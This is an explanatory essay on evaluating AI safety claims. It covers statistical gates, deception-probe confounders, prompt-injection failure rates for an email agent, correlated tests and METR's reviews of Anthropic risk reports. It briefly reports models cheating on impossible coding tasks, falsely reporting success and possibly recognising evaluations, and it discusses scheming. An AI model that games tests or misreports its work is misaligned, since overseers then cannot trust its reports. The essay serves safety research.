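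The 10% is an average over repeated uses, so it does not guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 features are false. It also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real features. Enkhbayar built them as if the features followed a normal distribution, which is a rough approximation for features that are often exactly zero. Some of the rejected features, which he describes as noise or spurious correlations, may have had effects too weak to detect.

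The method can't test a claim about one feature on its own, because with a 10% target it accepts either at least ten features or none. The knockoffs are also random, so the plan should fix the random seed. Otherwise a submitter could rerun the procedure until it accepted a favourite feature. An accepted feature predicts the label, but the model need not use it. In the deception example, the method would be right to accept a feature that tracks the length of the transcript.

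When an agent keeps inventing new hypotheses, the gatekeeper has no fixed list of them to work from. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that look for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as how often it draws orange cats when asked for cats in kitchens. Between 40% and 95% of the patterns that existing methods reported were false. They then tested the reported patterns on fresh queries and converted the results to e-values. If a list may contain K hypotheses, then for k of them to pass at a target false discovery rate of 10%, each of the k needs an e-value of at least 10K/k. With 50 hypotheses, a single finding needs an e-value of 500, but five findings need only 100 each.

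This reduced the share of false discoveries to about 10%, but it also lost 36% of the true ones. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, recovers some of the lost discoveries by using the number of hypotheses the agent actually tested instead of a maximum set in advance. It requires that the agent see only a rough band for the evidence on each hypothesis when deciding what to test next. Madras and colleagues studied behaviour, but the same rule could apply to claims about internals if each claim has a valid test on new data.

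### A real signal that isn't deception

A probe can pass every null search by detecting a real signal other than deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. In the first test, the false answers followed an instruction to play the character and the true ones followed an ordinary instruction. Most probes did well, but they could have done so by recognising the instruction. The second test put both kinds of answer after the same character instruction.

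The researchers also built a test in which the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false answer obeyed it. The table gives the chance that each probe, applied to Llama 3.3 70B, ranks a true answer as more truthful than a false one. It covers three of the published probes and a new one the researchers trained.

| How the probe was trained | Different instructions | Same instruction | True answer breaks a rule |
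|---|---|---|---|
| On answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 90% | 33% | 14% |
| On true statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 86% | 44% | 17% |
| On true and false replies to the same prompt | 91% | 90% | 3% |
| New probe, including cases where the true answer breaks an instruction | 98% | 98% | 100% |

A result near zero means the probe gets the order almost exactly backwards. The third probe would look excellent at a gate that used only the first two tests, even though it mostly tracks whether the model obeyed its instructions. Every published probe failed at least one of the researchers' tests for such alternative explanations.

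The researchers designed the new probe's training data to remove the confusion that the test measures, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. On another model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all their tests for alternative explanations almost perfectly but scored 17% when true and false answers followed the same character instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that there are other, undiscovered confounders.

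An ordinary holdout doesn't help if it has the same flaw as the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compares two probes that were both perfect on new examples where the true answer was also the prescribed one. On examples where the two answers differed, one probe scored 8% and the other 99%.

The gate also can't settle what should count as deception. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement as a lie even when the model is playing a character, because it may still mislead a user. Someone who wants to detect only intent to mislead would label the same transcripts differently. The submitter has to choose a definition before the search, name the most plausible rival explanations, and include tests for which the explanations predict different results. If the probe passes, the accepted claim should describe what those tests covered, for example "separates true from false answers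 in these settings, and does not merely track length or obedience."

### Journals for AI-written research

*Mirror* is a fully automated journal in which language models design, conduct and write up studies of language models. According to a description quoted by The Living Library, it aims to publish many papers, including ones with incremental and confirmatory findings, so that they can become training data for future AI research systems. A false claim accepted on its fifth submission could then mislead those systems as well as human readers.

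The account of Mirror quoted by the Alignment journal describes who writes the papers and what they may be about, but not what happens after a rejection. So a reader can't assume that a paper accepted at Mirror was submitted only once, unless the paper gives its submission history.

The Alignment journal has described a plan to have an AI system check submissions for significant errors that an editor can verify. At first, the system would only inform the editor. If it proved accurate, the journal would automatically return flagged papers with an explanation and an invitation to resubmit. Authors would have to affirm that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems.

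This is a reasonable way to handle visible errors, but an author's assurance that an error is fixed is weak evidence. The journal could also rerun the null searches whenever the analysis changes and print the number of attempts beside each accepted claim.

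## A gate for safety-case claims

A claim about a probe concerns one signal in one model, but a safety case combines many claims about what a system can do, how its safeguards work and who will use it. A developer whose case fails therefore has many more things it can change.

Suppose a company wants to release an AI agent that reads and answers email. The main danger is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a message. The company claims that fewer than 1% of such attacks succeed. Three attacks succeed in 348 trials, and the gatekeeper rejects the claim. The company can now revise the system, the tests, the argument or the stated scope.

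| Revision | Example | Evidence needed before the next decision |
|---|---|---|
| System | Add a filter that removes suspicious instructions | New trials of the whole revised system |
| Tests | Replace attacks that the company considers unrealistic | New trials with the replacements, reported beside the old results |
| Argument | Point out that a person approves every payment, so a successful attack does little harm | Evidence for the new premise, such as how often people approve bad payments |
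| Scope | Restrict the agent to messages in English | New trials within the narrower scope, and evidence that the restriction works |

A revision that only explains existing evidence more clearly needs no new evidence, but all four examples in the table need some. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) treats any repair after a failed test as a new attempt, which requires either new data or a sequential test that the developer declared beforehand.

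Narrowing the scope can be an honest response to a failure, but it is also an easy way to make old results look clean. Suppose the three failures fell at random, and the company can split the trials in half in ten unrelated ways, such as by language, message length or time of day. The chance that at least one of the twenty halves contains no failures is then 94%. The company also has to enforce the restriction, because removing German from the claim does not make anyone safer if the agent still answers messages in German.

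A company may have good reason to replace a faulty test, but it will look hardest for faults in the tests it failed. When a company objects to one of those tests, the gatekeeper should check whether the same objection applies to the tests the company passed.

### Motivated reasoning

Developers usually write the safety cases for their own systems. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, warn that this invites motivated reasoning, because the developer may be trying to show that a system is safe instead of finding out whether it is. Even an honest team that expects its model to be harmless may choose cyberattack tasks that are unlikely to bring out the model's real ability, and then take the low score as confirmation.

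Safety engineers had this worry long before AI developers adopted the method. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", the engineers' term for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They also cite Kelly's 2008 criticism of "shelf-ware", safety cases that nobody revisits once the system is in use. More recently, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

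Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence. In established industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of development and use it to record each hazard and what they did about it. On this view, Greenblatt's criticism applies to cases written at the end, not to the method itself. This answers only part of the worry, because an early start gives a team more chances to fix the system, but the same team still wants to release it.

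Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will be biased, so they propose that developers argue for safety as strongly as they can while challengers look for flaws. The challengers come first from the developers' own team, then from elsewhere in the company, and finally from outside, and the developers revise the case after each round. In one example the paper cites, outside reviewers of a missile-defence system found a risk of accidental launch. A participant credited this partly to the reviewers having no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

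A court also has a judge who works for neither side. If the company decides whether the challengers' objections have been answered, there is no independent judge, and the three rounds become another way for the company to revise its case until it is accepted. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering an objection should only restore the earlier confidence in a case or raise it further. A gatekeeper should be reluctant to raise it further unless the answer includes new evidence.

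The Assurance 2.0 method has a useful rule that counts unresolved objections against the developer. If investigators can neither confirm nor refute an objection, they treat the claim it targets, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported.

### The burden of proof

Many release rules do the opposite. Under a "no harm detected" rule, the gatekeeper releases a system unless tests find a statistically significant problem. Under a *non-inferiority* rule, the gatekeeper releases a new system only if tests show that it is not worse than the old one by more than an agreed tolerance. Gringras's study of scaffolds applied the same idea in both directions, with a two-point margin.

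Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a new model scores 20 points below the current one and the tolerance is 5 points. The second row below shows the chances of release they calculate for a test with a standard error of 10 points. The other rows use the same formula.

| Standard error of the test | Released under "no harm detected" | Released under non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 9% | Under 0.001% |
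| 10 points | 56% | 0.08% |
| 20 points | 81% | 0.8% |
| So large that the test is useless | 95% | 5% |

Smaller evaluations are usually noisier, so under the first rule a developer with a bad model improves its chances of passing by testing less. Under the second rule, a model beyond the tolerance never has more than a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, and developers of good models have a reason to test thoroughly.

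The gap widens when a model has to perform well on many kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model that improved in 31 task categories but fell by 2.2 points in another, exceeding the 2-point tolerance. With 512 test examples per category, the "no harm detected" rule released the model in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%. When the simulation included only the category that got worse, the rates were 92.7% and 2.9%.

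The first rule did worse with more categories because it corrected for multiple tests. That correction normally makes a gate stricter, but here it meant that each category needed stronger evidence of harm to block the release. The non-inferiority rule needs no correction for the number of categories, since the model must pass in all of them and has at most a 5% chance of passing in the harmful one.

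These data were synthetic. The model was only 0.2 points beyond the tolerance, which makes the harm very hard to detect. With a reasonably precise test, either rule would stop a much worse model. But a developer who revises a system until it just passes is likely to end up close to the limit.

A non-inferiority rule still has to account for the number of attempts. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 candidates, all slightly beyond the tolerance, and released any that passed at the 5% level. They released a harmful candidate in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The candidates' results were independent, whereas versions of one real model would tend to pass or fail together, so testing them without this correction would probably release a harmful one less often than in the simulation.

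The rule can also require more data than a developer has. Zhang and colleagues tried it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a tolerance of three points. Every proposed upgrade failed, although the upgrades were slightly more accurate on average than the existing network. Under the formula they used, even a new network that scored the same as the existing one would need about 6,700 examples per digit to pass. More efficient tests exist, but the gate still has to keep the old model when there is too little data.

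Permitted losses also add up. If ten upgrades each lose the 2 points the tolerance allows, the final model is 20 points worse than the first. The gatekeeper can prevent this by comparing every version with the same fixed reference.

### Three attempts to show a failure rate below 1%

The email agent has no predecessor, so the company must show that its failure rate is below a fixed limit of 1%. With only one attempt, 299 trials without a failure would be enough, as before. If the company could submit three versions with 299 trials each, and all three had a 1% failure rate, the chance that at least one passed would be 14%.

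With the shrinking budget described earlier, the total stays below 5% however many versions the company submits.

| Attempt | Share of the 5% budget | Clean trials required | Chance that an agent with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 348 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 486 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 567 | 57% |

On the first attempt, 3 of 348 attacks succeeded, a rate of 0.9%. This was below the limit, and a "no harm detected" rule would have released the agent. But an agent with a true rate of 1% would do at least that well 54% of the time, so the result is weak evidence for the claim.

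The company adds its filter and tries again. This time 1 of 486 new attacks succeeds, in a message written in German. The company restricts the agent to English and asks the gatekeeper to count the remaining trials as a pass. The gatekeeper refuses, because the company chose the restriction after seeing the failure. On the third attempt, none of 567 new attacks in English succeeds, and the gatekeeper accepts the narrower claim.

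The three attempts used 1,401 trials. If the company had agreed in advance to make at most three, the gatekeeper could have split the budget equally and required 408 trials for each, or 1,224 in all.

As with planted claims, a larger test that allows one failure is fairer to good agents. If the first attempt is planned as 532 trials with one failure allowed, it stays within the same 3.0% share, and an agent with a 0.1% failure rate passes 90% of the time instead of 71%.

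The trials must be random draws from what the agent will face in use, as in the earlier test of a failure rate. Attackers will adapt to a new filter, so the gatekeeper should collect new kinds of attack for each version.

Counting clean trials works for failures that testers can safely provoke hundreds of times. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials with a single submission to the gate, and nobody can run trials of an actual catastrophe. For the worst harms, a safety case has to combine indirect tests with an argument about what the results mean.

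### Tests that miss the same flaws

A gate can combine k tests by requiring a system to pass at least r of them. Whether this is safe depends on how often the tests make the same mistakes. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates the effect for tests that each miss an unsafe model 30% of the time and wrongly fail a safe one 5% of the time. The table shows the results for 20 such tests, and its last column assumes 100 unsafe candidates for every safe one.

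| Tests a model must pass | Unsafe models that pass, independent tests | Unsafe models that pass, correlation 0.3 | Passing models that are safe, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 0.004% | 4.5% | 18% |
| 18 of 20 | Under 0.0001% | 0.9% | 50% |
| 20 of 20 | Under 0.0001% | 0.09% | 86% |

The correlation makes an unsafe model about a thousand times as likely to pass 15 of the 20 tests, because a flaw that escapes one test tends to escape the others. Correlation between repeated attempts instead made a false claim less likely to get through, because the claim needed only one pass.

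Adding more tests of the same kind can solve the problem, but it may take thousands of tests and reject most safe models. In Pollanen's model, when every test must be passed, making 99% of passing models safe takes 8 independent tests, 74 tests at a correlation of 0.3, or 5,182 at 0.5. The share of safe models that pass falls from 66% to 30% and then to 10%.

Pollanen also describes a team that uses 12 tests to screen 500 versions of a model, ten of which are acceptable. If the correlation is 0.2, as the team assumes, and a version must pass all 12 tests, the team releases 0.4 unacceptable versions on average. If the correlation is actually 0.4, it releases an average of 4.3.

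These calculations come from a simple model, and a developer with a larger share of safe candidates would get better results. The correlation is also hard to measure, because it has to be measured separately among models known to be safe and models known to be unsafe, so public leaderboards don't reveal it. A gatekeeper who lacks such models should look for tests that work in different ways, and should not let passes on some tests make up for failing an essential requirement. The gatekeeper must also fix r in advance, or a developer whose model passes 15 tests will argue that 15 is enough.

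### Convincing assessments that are wrong

Safety arguments have similar weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues looked at a small part of a cyberattack safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that anyone can be that confident when the components involve predictions.

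AI agents may soon write much of this argument. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues in six steps that agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending sabotage.

1. Developers want an accurate estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
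2. Nobody can safely test this by giving a powerful system a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and probes, and judge what the results imply.
3. They also have to combine many results whose errors may be related.
4. People make systematic mistakes in both kinds of judgement. Agents trained on human approval will learn some of these mistakes, and human reviewers will miss them.
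5. Errors in agents' research will be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training for approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes, produce more work than people can check, share training data with one another, and may use arguments that no human can follow.
6. In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Here, an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

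They conclude that agents must learn to make these judgements reliably before developers depend on them, and that human approval alone can't teach this.

The third step matters even if every individual result is sound. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is scheming, and ten studies all come out favourably. Each study would always come out favourably for a safe system and half the time for a scheming one. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 0.02%. Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption with a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case they would all come out favourably even for a scheming system. The chance of scheming then falls only to about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than with independent studies, and further studies that share the assumption would hardly reduce it.

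Published arguments have this structure. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely rests on four others, about earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training actually used, and tests of the models' alignment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If they do, the evidence from earlier models and from current tests could both be too optimistic for the same reason.

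The fifth step is the easiest to dispute. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons why agents' errors should be harder to catch than human errors, but no measurements comparing the two. They mention that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, but they concede that many such errors are still easy to catch. Operators can also check agents using logs and null replays, which they can't do with human researchers. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would help settle the question, in which one team would hide errors in a collection of research papers and another would try to find them with agents' help.

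Someone could also object to the sixth step because developers can try out their methods on weaker systems, where mistakes are survivable. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for systems below human level but doubt that the methods will keep working above it. They also don't think a developer can avoid the problem of combining evidence by relying on a few decisive studies, because choosing those studies takes the same kind of judgement.

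They consider two ways to train agents for these tasks. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope the skill transfers, but they could confirm that it had only if they were able to judge the hard task. Developers could also break a hard question into parts that people can check, for example by having two agents debate it. Some parts would still need difficult judgements, and someone would have to combine the answers while allowing for errors they share.

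The argument shows that reviewers' approval can be weak evidence, but not how often automated assessments will be wrong. It also applies to any gate that allows revision, even if no one trains the agent further. If a draft contains ten errors and the reviewer can notice only seven, repeated revision will eventually remove those seven, and the reviewer will approve a draft that still contains the other three.

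### The gate for safety cases

1. The developer states the claim, the uses it covers and the highest acceptable failure rate. The developer also states what will happen if the case fails, such as keeping the old system or releasing nothing.
2. The gatekeeper fixes the tests, the tolerances, the error budget and the rule for combining results, and puts the burden of proof on the developer.
3. The gatekeeper checks the tests on systems known to be unsafe, for example a model deliberately trained to have the dangerous ability. This measures how often the tests miss a problem and how often they miss the same one.
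4. The developer lists every premise with its evidence, and marks the assumptions that several premises share.
5. Challengers who gain nothing from a release look for objections. The claim cannot pass while a serious objection remains unsettled.
6. The gatekeeper freezes the system and tests it on new trials. An inconclusive result counts as a failure.
7. After a failure, the developer declares what it changed in the system, tests, argument or scope. The gatekeeper then opens a new attempt with its own share of the budget and asks for the evidence that the change requires.
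8. The gatekeeper publishes an entry for every attempt, including failures, with the date, the version, the claim, the result and the changes since the last attempt.
9. An outside reviewer with access to the full record reports separately on whether the claim is probably true and whether the evidence establishes it. The developer may remove dangerous or confidential details but cannot block the report, and the reviewer may say what kind of evidence is missing.
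10. The acceptance expires when the developer changes the system or its use in a way the case does not cover.

A public record has two drawbacks. Attackers could learn about a weakness from it before the developer has fixed it, so the gatekeeper may need to publish the entry at once and the technical details later. Developers could also test less if every bad result became public, so the record should cover only formal attempts, leaving developers free to find problems privately during development.

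### Outside review in practice

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which serve much the same purpose as safety cases. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

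This claim would have passed a gate that required only the reviewers' agreement, but not one that required evidence ruling out dangerous misalignment.

The reviewers saw Anthropic's internal report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and could not have discovered why.

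The reviewers worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. The veto right still matters, because readers would never hear of a review that a developer had blocked. Published reviews could therefore be skewed towards favourable ones, just as published results can be.

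METR had much wider access for an assessment it published in November, but could tell the public less about what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say whether they depended on redacted material, and note important evidence that it could not discuss. Readers therefore know that this evidence exists, but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

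In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has also revised risk reports after METR reviewed them. METR (2026) examined the part of a February report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the argument relied on a small staff survey and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

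METR then reviewed an updated version of the section and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated edition). METR published both reviews, explained the differences in an appendix, and recommended that readers use the first, which covered the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. METR (2026) likewise reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model, dated 11 February and 3 March. Readers of both sets of reviews can see what the first submission lacked, which is the purpose of a public record of attempts.

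Such a record should also cover changes to the gate. Anthropic's August report lists the changes to its safety policy since the previous risk report, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A developer may have good reasons to change a threshold, but for at least one round it should report whether its models would have passed under the old one.
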